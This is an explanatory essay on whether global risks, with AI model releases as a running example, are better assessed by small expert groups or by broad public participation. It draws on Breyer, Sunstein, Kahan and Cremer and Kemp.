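# Assessing global risks: open participatory platforms or small expert groups

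## What assessing a global risk involves, and who does it

A global risk is a risk of harm to people across much of the world, wherever its cause arises. Examples include pandemics, nuclear war and large asteroid impacts, and many researchers and governments now add advanced artificial intelligence. Specialists call a risk a global catastrophic risk when the possible harm is very large, with human extinction as the extreme case. People disagree about who should estimate such risks, judge whether they are acceptable and act on them. Some would give the work to a small expert group, meaning a few to a few dozen appointed specialists whose judgment settles the matter. Others prefer a participatory platform, which is a standing system, online or not, where many people contribute evidence, estimates or value judgments under published rules.

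Most technical definitions of risk combine the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) is a non-profit that advises regulators and policymakers. Its *Introduction to the IRGC Risk Governance Framework* (2017) defines risk more broadly, as uncertainty about and severity of consequences for "something that humans value". The reference to value matters in choosing between open platforms and small expert groups, because a specialist can know more than other people about probabilities without knowing more about what those people value.

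### Four tasks

Assessing a global risk involves four tasks: framing the question, estimating likelihood and harm (risk assessment), judging whether the risk is acceptable (risk evaluation), and making the binding choice (the risk decision). Standards bodies divide the work slightly differently. For example, a company might have to decide whether to release an AI model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Defenders could use the model to repair those flaws, but criminals could use it to break into computer systems.

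Framing means deciding which question to ask. The company could ask how much damage criminals would do with the model, how much more they would do than they already do with tools on the market, or whether defenders would prevent more damage than criminals would add. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers of the most capable systems handle risk and found that they use quite different baselines: human performance, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. If every company compares its new model with the last release, total risk can climb even though each increase looks small.

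The way a question is framed also affects the headline figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which specialists give estimates anonymously over several rounds, with feedback in between. Assuming the world carries on as usual, the 272 participants gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. When they assumed practical countermeasures, only five risks stayed above 10%. The examples of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the percentages might have been quite different with a higher financial threshold.

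Non-specialists can also help frame a risk. A hospital administrator may think of ambulances turned away during a cyberattack, which a malware analyst might not. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey of 960 people in the United States, who named a wide range of risks, although earlier research had suggested that public awareness was narrow. The survey also found that people can use generative AI tools competently and still know nothing about harms that arise while companies are developing them.

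Estimation comes next. Ziosi and colleagues sketch a simple case in which moderately resourced criminals attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The criminals use AI to collect email addresses, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages. Help at each step can raise both the number of attacks and the share that succeed. The expected yearly loss is then:

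attempts × share that succeed × average loss per success

With invented figures, 10,000 attempts a year, a 2% success rate and an average loss of $200,000 per success add up to $40 million in annual losses. If the new model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, losses rise to $120 million, so the release adds $80 million. But if a rival's model has already raised attempts to 18,000 and the success rate to 3%, losses are $108 million before the release, which adds only $12 million. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only because of the baseline that somebody chose during framing.

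Real inputs are harder to get. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey of AI risks and governance by a Beijing-based international organisation, cites tests in which leading models independently carried out multistep attacks on practice networks with no active defenders. The same models could not yet complete a whole attack against well-defended targets. Estimating the number of successful attacks on actual firms from such results takes judgment. Where records are sparse, assessors often use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining specialists' estimates. For this task, the choice between experts and the public depends on who estimates more accurately, which a track record could in principle show.

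A track record cannot settle whether a risk is acceptable. Even if everyone agreed on the $80 million, they could still disagree about the benefits of the release and who should bear the loss. IRGC sorts risks into acceptable, tolerable and intolerable. Acceptable risks need no reduction. People may take tolerable risks for the sake of the benefits if they also take steps to reduce them. No such steps can make an intolerable risk tolerable.

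Some industries put figures on these limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the aviation limit. AI developers mostly set their own limits as capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards. A capability threshold for hacking is based on what the model can do, and often leaves out how many attackers there are and how well their targets can defend themselves.

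Few outsiders have much say in where these limits are set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' published safety policies, gave one developer 0% for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk. The score reflects a lack of evidence, so the developer may have consulted people privately. Knowing how malware works doesn't give someone special standing to decide how much ransomware a town's clinics should tolerate, though judging this well requires understanding the estimates.

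The decision is the binding choice to release the model, offer it only to vetted customers, delay it or withhold it, and today the developer normally makes it. If the risk is too high, the developer should add safeguards and reassess the risk, repeating this until the risk falls within the limit or the developer cancels the release. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues found that outsiders know far less about how companies make those internal decisions than about how they make release decisions.

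The dispute over this last task is about who has authority and who is accountable for the result. The same body can involve many people in one task and only a few in another, so "expert-led" or "participatory" may not describe it well. For example, a regulator might invite anyone to propose harms for study, leave the estimates to six engineers, ask a citizens' assembly (a group chosen by lottery to resemble the population) how much risk is tolerable, and have one official sign the order.

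### Where the tasks run together

The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) is the classic attempt to separate facts from policy. The committee that wrote it studied how US agencies regulate cancer-causing chemicals. It defined risk assessment as using facts to establish the health effects of a hazard, and risk management as weighing policy options in light of those effects and of social, economic and political concerns. Risk management in this sense includes both evaluation and decision.

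The committee did not claim that assessment was free of policy. Assessors often have data only on high doses and must pick a mathematical curve to infer the effects of low doses. When several curves fit the data, the choice depends partly on how cautious to be. People assessing AI risks face the same difficulty when they use results from an undefended practice network to infer the risk to real firms. One competent assessor may assume that the results carry over, while another may assume that ordinary defences would stop most attacks.

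The committee recommended addressing this problem with written guidelines that fix such choices in advance. It advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation, because assessors and regulators need to talk to each other, and it found no clear advantage in any one administrative structure. D. Warner North, a committee member, recalled in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that it had also asked agencies to publish their assessments and submit them to outside scientists for review before making decisions. IRGC goes somewhat further and wants different people responsible for understanding a risk and for managing it, with both groups sharing the framing and the evaluation. Under either approach, the people who estimate a risk make some value judgments, which outsiders can contest only if they can see them.

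### Number, diversity, expertise and power

People who call a body "open" or "closed" may mean any of four things: how many people take part, how different they are from one another, how much they know about the subject, and how much power they have over the outcome. These vary independently. The Delphi study had 272 participants from many countries, all of them AI experts, with no power over any release. The American survey had more than three times as many participants, who needed no expertise and had no power either. A company's release committee might have five members with deep expertise and the power to make the final decision. If all five work for the company, adding twenty colleagues would make the committee larger without much changing its diversity, expertise or power.

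A group can be diverse in discipline, nationality, financial interest or exposure to the harm. Ten cryptographers from ten countries, for example, are diverse only in nationality. Groups often lack diversity in exposure. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for addressing them to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

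IRGC recommends choosing participants according to the type of risk. Regulators and industry experts can handle a simple risk through routine procedures. A complex risk calls for outside scientists as well. An uncertain risk calls for involving the people it affects, who should help decide how to proceed. Where values conflict, IRGC recommends a debate across society. A model that helps attackers is complex, uncertain and contested, so the scheme points towards broad involvement, though IRGC also warns that an overly inclusive process can end in indecision. People who take part in a debate may also have no power over the decision.

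### Capture, compromise and honest error

Capture is a steady shift in a body's judgments in favour of an interest it should judge impartially, whether or not its members act in bad faith. For example, testers who own shares in the company could come, over several years, to count every borderline result as a pass without any of them lying. Compromise is the control of a particular member or channel by bribery, threat, dismissal or infiltration. A ransomware gang might pay one tester to drop a finding, or a manager might sack the tester who reported it. Honest error is a mistake that involves neither capture nor compromise, such as when testers underrate the model because they fail to give it a tool that real attackers would give it.

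A single wrong estimate rarely shows whether the assessors made an honest error or their judgment was captured by an interest. Over many cases, honest errors should fall on both sides, or at least lean one way for reasons unrelated to anyone's advantage, while captured judgments lean towards the interest. But there are very few global catastrophes to check estimates against.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes an extreme disagreement about the chance that laboratory research on influenza would set off a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby made one estimate and Ron Fouchier made another. Both sides multiplied the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability of a biosecurity failure, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Two careful people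 can read a thin historical record very differently, so the size of the gap is not evidence that either side's interests shaped its estimate, even though Fouchier did such research himself and Lipsitch had publicly opposed it.

Some bias fits none of these descriptions. For example, Beard and colleagues note that Martin Hellman, who estimated the probability of nuclear war, openly selected his evidence to avoid appearing alarmist.

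### Legitimacy and competence

Legitimacy here means people's acceptance of a body's right to judge, and competence means accuracy and sound reasoning. A body can have either without the other. Many Europeans distrusted the safety evidence that companies submitted for genetically modified crops, and in 2015 the European Union allowed member states to restrict or ban the cultivation of crops it had already authorised. Governments could do this without showing that the scientists were wrong.

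Officials can also use experts' authority to make their own statements more credible. In 2009, six days before an earthquake struck the Italian town of L'Aquila, seven members of a national risk commission met local authorities. According to IRGC, the scientists explained how uncertain the evidence was, but the authorities then told residents that the scientists had concluded no major earthquake was impending. Prosecutors charged the commission members with manslaughter, and higher courts later cleared the scientists.

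Legitimacy and competence can also increase together. The North Sea herring fishery collapsed in 1975 after regulators ignored warnings of low stocks. When they received similar warnings in 1995, regulators considered both the science and the concerns of fishermen, who took part in the decision to impose quotas. The stock recovered by 2003 without a closure. IRGC attributes the recovery to this combination, but regulators also acted much faster the second time, and it is impossible to tell from one fishery which change mattered more.

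### Who does this work for AI in late 2026

Several groups assess the risks of AI. Developers test their own models and decide whether to release them. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also run tests. International panels, including a UN scientific panel on AI, summarise the evidence. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect probability estimates from volunteers, and public consultations take comments from anyone who chooses to reply. The World Internet Conference proposes dividing responsibility by who controls the models, who has the information and who can respond. Governments would set the rules, companies would test and fix their systems, and specialist bodies would verify the results. The public would provide "feedback and oversight", so others would set the limits of acceptable risk.

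## The case for small expert groups

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a US Supreme Court justice, made an influential case for giving risk regulation to a small expert group. He wrote about toxic waste, asbestos and pesticides rather than global catastrophes, but his argument about how a democracy decides which dangers deserve money and attention applies to any long list of risks.

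Breyer began by pointing out that Americans spend much more to save a life under some rules than under others. Many of his figures appear in Zubler's book note (1994), which has the same title as Breyer's book, *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, and in Williams's review, *Risk Regulations and Its Hazards* (1995).

| Measure | Approximate cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Fire protection in aircraft cabins | $100,000 |
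| Bans on many uses of asbestos | $25–29 million |
| Limits on benzene in workplaces | $180 million |
| Removing asbestos from schools | $250 million |
| A rule on hazardous waste disposal | $4.2 billion |

The range for the asbestos bans comes from dividing a cost of $200 million by the seven or eight lives they would have saved over 13 years.

Breyer blamed such gaps partly on what he called tunnel vision, in which an agency pursues its mission so keenly that it tries to remove the last tenth of a risk at enormous cost. In one case, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a private party to spend an extra $9.3 million cleaning up a waste dump in New Hampshire so that children could safely eat the soil 245 days a year instead of 70. There were no children in the area, and at least half of the volatile chemicals would have evaporated by 2000 without the extra cleanup.

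Agencies also chose their targets haphazardly and overlooked the side effects of their rules. The EPA expected its proposed rules on sewage sludge to save one life every five years, but they would have increased incineration, causing two cancer deaths a year.

### The vicious circle

The circle in Breyer's title consists of public perception, Congress and scientific uncertainty. Breyer thought people reason sensibly from what they know but learn about risks mainly through dramatic stories. The United States had 26,000 waste dumps, and roughly half of all places have above-average cancer rates, so many dumps would be near high cancer rates by chance. A few reports of such coincidences can convince people that the dumps cause the cancer. In 1990, the EPA's Science Advisory Board compared public and expert views of risks. The public worried about industrial pollution of waterways and cared little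 about radon, an invisible radioactive gas that collects in homes, while the experts ranked radon as the greater risk.

Congress responds to these fears. Williams explains that each subcommittee tends to see the problem it has studied as the most urgent. Some laws ban an activity if the EPA misses a deadline for regulating it. EPA officials also know that a congressional hearing is much more likely to criticise them for being lenient than for being strict.

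Officials then have to write rules without firm numbers. If a dose gives cancer to 50 rodents in 100, they typically assume that a thousandth of that dose, adjusted for body size, will give cancer to 50 people in 100,000. Other assumptions can be just as plausible. Breyer gave the example of aflatoxin, a mould poison that occurs in peanuts and grain, for which two scientifically plausible models gave risks that differed by a factor of 40,000. His critic Peter Montague quotes the example in Rachel's Hazardous Waste News' *Risk Assessment* (1994).

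Because the science doesn't settle which assumption to use, campaigners can credibly accuse an agency of choosing one that is too lax. The accusation alarms the public, Congress demands tougher rules, and the agency becomes more cautious. The new rules look arbitrary too, so people trust regulators less when the next scare comes.

### Breyer's remedy

Breyer doubted that the public or Congress would change much, so he proposed changing the regulators. He wanted a small, centralised administrative group, with staff from a new civil service career path that would rotate them through executive, legislative and administrative offices. His model was the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House budget office that already reviewed major regulations but had few scientists and little authority. He gave the new group five features:

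- A mission to build a coherent system for regulating risk, set priorities and work out where resources would reduce risk most. An agency that handles only waste has little reason to ask whether radon matters more.
- Jurisdiction across agencies, so that it could spot conflicts like the one over sludge. Breyer also wanted it to move money, for example from toxic waste to vaccination or prenatal care.
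- Some political insulation, so that it could withstand pressure from the public, Congress and other political sources. Otherwise a single scare could reorder its priorities.
- Prestige, to attract capable staff. Breyer also hoped that a record of competence would gradually win public trust, and he pointed to the armed forces, which Americans trusted even though they are not an open institution.
- Authority to get results, since agencies could ignore a group that only gave advice. Breyer suggested that it might even review whether agencies' rules were "arbitrary" or "capricious", a legal test that courts apply.

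Moving money from one risk to another is harder than Breyer's examples suggest. In the New Hampshire case, a private party would have paid the $9.3 million for the extra cleaning, so cancelling the work would not have given a vaccination programme any money.

### Sunstein on fear

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, adds a psychological argument. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he recommends giving more authority to politically insulated experts who use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a rule's benefits with its costs, usually in monetary terms. In an earlier essay, *The Laws of Fear* (2001), he similarly wrote that sensible policies "will follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people".

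Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when people feel strong emotions about a danger, they focus on how bad the outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. Suppose the public is ranking two hypothetical hazards. Each year, hazard A has a one in a million chance of killing a million people, and hazard B has a one in 100 chance of killing 5,000. On average, A kills one person a year and B kills 50. Participants who think only about the worst case will rank A first, and they will keep it there even if scientists discover that A is a hundred times less likely than previously thought.

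Someone can rank A first without neglecting probability, though. A million deaths at once might destroy a country, and a person who understands the odds could consider that worth extra effort to prevent. The evidence of probability neglect is a failure to respond to new information about the odds.

Availability cascades distort a ranking differently. The term, from Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), refers to a chain reaction in which people's expressions of concern make a danger more prominent, and therefore more believable to others. Cascades start from the availability heuristic, which leads people to think a risk is greater when they can easily recall examples of it. Sunstein notes in *Fear and Liberty* (2004) that prominent incidents can make a risk seem far more serious than it is.

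On a participatory platform, a cascade might start with a video of a drone crash that persuades 50 people to rank drones first. Later visitors who know nothing about drones take the 50 votes as evidence. Others have doubts but say nothing, because they don't want to seem callous. Journalists then report that the public is afraid of drones, which brings more votes. One video could lead to a thousand votes this way, while no cascade starts for a slower danger such as antibiotic resistance.

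These errors can also make people worry too little. People can't recall a catastrophe that has never happened, so the availability heuristic could lead them to rank an unprecedented global risk too low. In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) uses the title word for both excessive fear and the neglect of serious dangers.

Experts are prone to the same biases as everyone else, so their advantage depends largely on the procedures they follow. Cost-benefit analysis, for example, requires them to write down a probability that others can check. This helps less when there is little evidence, as in the dispute over influenza research.

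### Consistency, accountability and time

A single group can also apply the same assumptions to every risk. Ten separate panels could each do careful work and still produce results that can't be compared, much as AI developers now measure added risk against different baselines. A group can be consistent without putting the same price on every life, since, as Zubler points out, people reasonably demand more compensation for larger risks. But he reads Breyer as saying that the gaps between rules are too large for any such reason to explain.

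However, the Carnegie Commission, which studied US risk regulation in the same period, rejected the idea of a single body for risk assessment because the existing agencies offered a healthy diversity of views. If one central group chose the wrong aflatoxin model, every agency would make the same mistake.

Breyer also argued that a central group would be easier to hold to account, because it would replace many scattered decisions with fewer policy choices with published criteria, and Congress and the public would know who was responsible. Legislators can question or replace named officials, but not a crowd. Accountability is hard to combine with political insulation, because officials whom nobody can pressure are also hard to correct. The two are compatible only if Congress supervises the general criteria and leaves individual rulings alone.

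Supporters of small groups also point to the time it takes to master a technical subject. When Oregon ranked medical treatments for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, eleven commissioners each worked at least 20 hours a week for 18 months. That comes to about 1,500 hours each, which few volunteers could spare.

Pildes and Sunstein (1995), in *Reinventing the Regulatory State*, describe both the Oregon commission and an experiment that supports the opposite conclusion. The Public Agenda Foundation, a private organisation, brought citizens together for three hours to consider subjects such as solid waste and global warming. Participants watched balanced 15-minute videos and talked in groups of twelve. Many changed their minds, and on many issues their views came to resemble those of experts. Experts tended to blame the remaining differences on ignorance,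 but the participants saw different values at stake.

Three hours was enough for citizens to judge options that other people had prepared. Preparing those options and checking the models behind them takes far longer, so lack of time is a much stronger reason to give that work to small expert groups.

### Interest groups and elitism

Williams, also a federal appeals judge, admired Breyer's account of wasteful regulation but complained of its "almost complete neglect" of interest-group politics. He doubted that even brilliant technocrats could neutralise those groups. If a wasteful rule survives because a company or campaign benefits from it, correcting public misperceptions won't remove it.

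Breyer mentioned interest groups among the forces that influence regulators' assumptions, and he wanted insulation partly to resist such pressure. But organised groups can reach insulated officials too. Esty reports in *What's the Risk in Risk?* that the head of the EPA removed risk from the agency's list of guiding principles, apparently at the request of environmental leaders.

Insulating a small expert group from politics doesn't rule out capture. A central group may protect decisions from voters while making it easier for lobbyists to know whom to approach. In 1981, President Reagan gave the US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) the job of reviewing major regulations. According to Pildes and Sunstein, critics complained that the secrecy of these reviews let regulated industries dictate policy, and that a handful of officials lacked the time and expertise to do them properly.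 President Clinton kept central review in 1993 but tried to curb the influence of private factions, and his order cut the number of rules under review, perhaps by half.

The charge of elitism came up at Breyer's Supreme Court confirmation hearing in July 1994. Joseph Biden, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, called Breyer "presumptuous and elitist" and said he was delighted that Breyer couldn't take his policy ideas into the court. Breyer had answered this objection in the book by arguing that representative democracy already depends on delegation, and that clearer lines of authority give the public more control. One witness told the committee that Breyer opposed deregulation in health and safety and wanted to put limited resources where many lives were at stake. The committee approved his nomination unanimously, as President Clinton noted in his *Statement on the Senate Judiciary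 Committee Vote* (1994), but the senators were not voting on his regulatory plan.

If "elitist" just means that officials make decisions, almost every government agency is elitist. Zubler raised a narrower objection to Breyer's claim that someone reading a drug label wants to know what to do, not the probability of harm. Zubler replied that patients have different goals and attitudes to risk, so no single instruction suits them all.

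Pildes and Sunstein likewise thought that Breyer left too little room for public judgments. Sunstein was more sympathetic to those judgments in 1995 than he was in *Laws of Fear*. Breyer argued that the public mainly wants to save more lives rather than fewer. Pildes and Sunstein partly agreed, but they noted that people may be willing to pay three times as much to prevent a death from cancer as to prevent an instant death. People also care whether a risk is voluntary, fairly shared or irreversible. If a cancer death counts three times as much as an instant death, a programme that prevents 10 cancer deaths outranks one that prevents 25 instant deaths. Toxicologists can apply that weight, but they can't use toxicology to determine whether it is right.

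Other critics doubted that the group would earn the trust Breyer expected. Pollak (1995), in *Regulating Risks*, questioned whether quantitative risk assessment could ever be scientific enough to earn it. Montague observed that the armed forces, which Breyer had used as a model, had plenty of experts and very little public oversight, yet still helped create the chemical pollution that regulators were trying to clean up.

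The US Department of Energy's attempt to site nuclear waste in Nevada also gives reason for doubt. Officials and their technical experts blamed public opposition on ignorance and irrationality, and the department's own actions damaged its credibility. It then reorganised and promised to manage risk better, but Pildes and Sunstein thought trust could not be restored so easily.

### Errors or values

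Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, argued that Sunstein had misunderstood many disputes about risk. They said that people tend to adopt beliefs about danger that fit their vision of a good society, a tendency they called cultural cognition. For example, someone who values free enterprise may resist the idea that industry is endangering the climate, because accepting it would justify restrictions on business. This helps explain why climate change and nuclear power divide members of the public from each other, and not only from experts. If people's fears express their values, then experts who set those fears aside are discarding values as well as factual mistakes. Kahan and colleagues did offer one defence of Sunstein's plan, which was that expert analysis might keep the law out of a bitter contest over whose vision of society it endorses.

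Sunstein answered that cultural cognition is mostly a product of bounded rationality, the limits on people's time, knowledge and reasoning. Someone who can't study nuclear power, for example, may adopt their friends' opinion of it. He said officials should respect people's values, but that ignoring their factual errors is hardly undemocratic. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, replied that a commitment to democracy forbids dismissing people's perceptions of risk as mere products of bounded rationality, and that worldviews affect experts' assessments too.

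*The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested whether cultural cognition substitutes for knowledge and careful reasoning. If it does, people who know more science and are better with numbers should rely on it less, and the gap between cultural groups should shrink.

The researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, answered basic questions about physics and biology, and solved 14 mathematical problems. They also answered questions about their values, which the researchers used to identify "hierarchical individualists", who favour established authority and dislike collective interference, and "egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective responsibility.

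Hierarchical individualists rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. Egalitarian communitarians with higher scores in science and mathematics were slightly more concerned (a correlation of 0.08), while hierarchical individualists with higher scores were slightly less concerned (−0.12). The gap between the two groups was therefore larger among people with higher scores, and the same pattern held for nuclear power.

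Each of these correlations accounts for less than 2% of the variation in concern within its group. The survey also can't show that learning more science causes people's views to diverge. The researchers provisionally suggested that people gain more from agreeing with their friends and colleagues than from being right about the climate, and that skilled reasoners are better at finding evidence for their group's position. Kahan says in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Is cultural cognition an instance of "bounded rationality"?* (2016) that later experiments supported this account.

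The findings weaken Sunstein's diagnosis more than his remedy. A factual error is still an error when an intelligent person makes it out of group loyalty. Kahan accepts that if everyone reasons this way, society will be slower to agree on the dangers it really faces. The results even support Breyer's doubt that educating the public would settle these disputes.

But the study's results also raise a problem for small expert groups. If skilled reasoners are good at defending what their own side believes, specialists may be too. The study didn't test specialists working in their own fields, so it doesn't show how large the problem is. If all the members of a group share a worldview, none of them is likely to notice the problem.

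### Which tasks the case covers

The case for small expert groups is strongest for estimating likelihood and harm, where training, time and written calculations matter most. Even for these estimates, Breyer and Sunstein mainly compare experts with an untrained public. They don't show that six specialists would do better than a well-run platform that collects estimates from hundreds of specialists.

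The case for letting experts frame the question is mixed. A group that looks across agencies can notice that a rule on sludge will cause deaths by leading to incineration. But if the group measures success in lives saved per dollar, it has already decided to leave out who bears the risk and whether they chose it.

The case for small expert groups is weakest when they must judge whether a risk is acceptable. Breyer imagined scientists identifying people whose genes make them unusually likely to develop cancer from certain chemicals. He suggested that counselling these people on how to avoid exposure might work better than restricting the chemicals for everyone. Experts can estimate how many cancers each policy would prevent, but whether these people have a right to stronger protection is a moral question.

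Consistency and accountability are good reasons to put a few named people in charge of the binding decision. These reasons don't justify letting them choose their own criteria, which would have to come from a legislature or from the public in some other way.

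## The case for broad participation

Breyer and Sunstein wanted to protect risk policy from the public's mistakes, but Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), worry more about the experts' mistakes. At the time, they worked at Oxford and Cambridge institutes that study existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or similarly permanent damage to humanity's future. They argue that their field's outlook is too narrow for it to advise governments on which risks humanity should take, and that ordinary citizens should approve its recommendations before anyone acts on them.

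### A narrow field

Cremer and Kemp call the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in using technology to turn humans into beings with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians want the universe to contain as much well-being as possible, so they want as many happy people as possible to exist. Strong longtermists think people should, at least in some situations, choose whatever has the best effects on the distant future.

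Few people seem to hold all three beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey covered the general public, and Cremer and Kemp want much more research on what people around the world hope for from the distant future.

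The field's staff and money also come from a small part of society. Most researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and technology billionaires have provided much of the funding. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, founded by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million in grants for potential risks from AI, though not all the grants concerned existential risks.

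Scholars in the field can influence policy even if they don't make the decisions themselves. Cremer and Kemp point out that the field's ideas had already reached a report by the UN Secretary-General, and that a think tank was passing its advice to the British government.

### Values in definitions and numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers shaped the field, counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Many people would find it strange that this definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

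Toby Ord, another philosopher, avoids the problem by defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without specifying what that potential is. He suggests that humanity first make itself safe and then take time to reflect on what it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. A transhumanist may think slower technical progress threatens it, while someone else may think faster progress does. Cremer and Kemp find Bostrom's definition easier to challenge than Ord's because Bostrom states his values openly. They accept that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction itself.

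Numbers can hide value judgments too. Researchers often compare policies by expected value, which is an outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bostrom considers a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will live in the future, which gives an expected 10⁵² people. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰) would then be worth 10³² lives. Bostrom's published figure is lower, at 10²⁰ lives, but it still exceeds the benefit of any ordinary good deed.

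If the calculation includes only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the same reduction in risk saves less than a billionth of one life. The two results differ because the first depends on a moral premise, that possible people count as much as living ones, and on a guess about how many there could be. A minister who sees only the final figure would not know that it depends on these assumptions.

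Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the causes and likelihood of catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different possible societies. The National Research Council had recommended a similar separation for cancer-causing chemicals. Like the council's committee, Cremer and Kemp don't expect the separation to be complete, and they say risk analysis will always be partly subjective.

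### Three reasons to democratise

The first argument for broad participation is that humanity's future belongs to everyone. Researchers who want to protect the whole species are taking part in a communal project, so they need compelling grounds for excluding anyone's views. This argument doesn't depend on whether the public estimates risks well.

The second reason is that diverse groups make better judgments. Cremer and Kemp rely partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers beats a more uniform group of individually better ones. They expect the field to make better predictions if it recruits people who think differently, flattens its hierarchies and avoids conflicts of interest. This argument supports hiring a wider range of researchers as much as it supports consulting the public. A hundred citizens who have all read the same briefing might bring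 less varied knowledge than ten researchers from ten disciplines.

Third, democratic approval can block dangerous remedies. Cremer and Kemp think it very unlikely that ordinary citizens would consider sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the chance of an intergalactic utopia, whereas a techno-utopian calculation could support it. They add that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. But this evidence comes from elected governments, so it is little help in judging whether citizens' assemblies would do better than parliaments.

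### Response risk and the stomp reflex

The third reason depends on response risk, the harm that measures against a risk may cause. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, includes this risk in its assessments. For example, governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or volcanic eruption then stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming the particles had masked would arrive very quickly.

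Suppose a surveillance scheme cut the chance of a global catastrophe from 2% to 1% but created a 0.5% chance of a permanent dictatorship. If the dictatorship would be as bad as the catastrophe, the scheme lowers the overall danger from 2% to the equivalent of 1.5%. If it would be three times as bad, the scheme raises the danger to the equivalent of 2.5%. Whether the scheme is worthwhile depends on how bad people think a dictatorship would be. In the 2024 version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp say the field currently poses a high response risk.

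Cremer and Kemp are particularly concerned about what they call the "stomp reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority and hide it from scrutiny. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers of detention and surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency, and they helped bring down the Weimar Republic in Germany. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the disaster. The provisions may not have caused the deaths, though, since a government that is already struggling may use more of them.

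Their main example is nuclear command. The threat of sudden war persuaded the United States to give the president alone the power to launch nuclear weapons, an arrangement the scholar Elaine Scarry calls a "thermonuclear monarchy". Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up a telephone and have 70 million people dead within 25 minutes. The threat of sudden war also justified unprecedented secrecy in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which weakened democratic control over them.

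This example shows that fear of a catastrophe can concentrate power. It is much harder to tell whether shared control would have been safer, because nobody knows how it would have worked in a crisis. This example and the Patriot Act also both come from a democracy, so elections alone didn't prevent the stomp reflex. Cremer and Kemp would answer that existing democracies are deeply imperfect and that they want citizens to deliberate.

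They cite Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) as an example of a scholar recommending dangerous remedies. Bostrom considers what would happen if someone discovered a technology that destroys civilisation by default, such as a weapon of mass destruction that almost anyone could build. He concludes that survival might require strong global governance and constant surveillance of everyone. He imagines people wearing "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones, while officials watch the recordings and send police or drones to stop suspicious activity.

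Cremer and Kemp raise several objections. An aspiring autocrat could use the idea to undermine democratic institutions. There is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorism in the United States. The armed forces, technology companies and powerful states that create many of the hazards would often run the surveillance. Cremer and Kemp also dispute Bostrom's view that halting the dangerous technology is hardly realistic, since a 1976 treaty banning the hostile use of weather modification seems to have curtailed research on it.

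### What Cremer and Kemp ask for

Cremer and Kemp ask researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions, borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, and recruit people with different beliefs and backgrounds. Policy recommendations for reducing risk should then pass through deliberative assemblies and "await the approval of a wider pool of ordinary citizens". Kemp, Xu and colleagues later argue in *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* (2022) that the assessment and governance of extreme climate risks must also be democratic.

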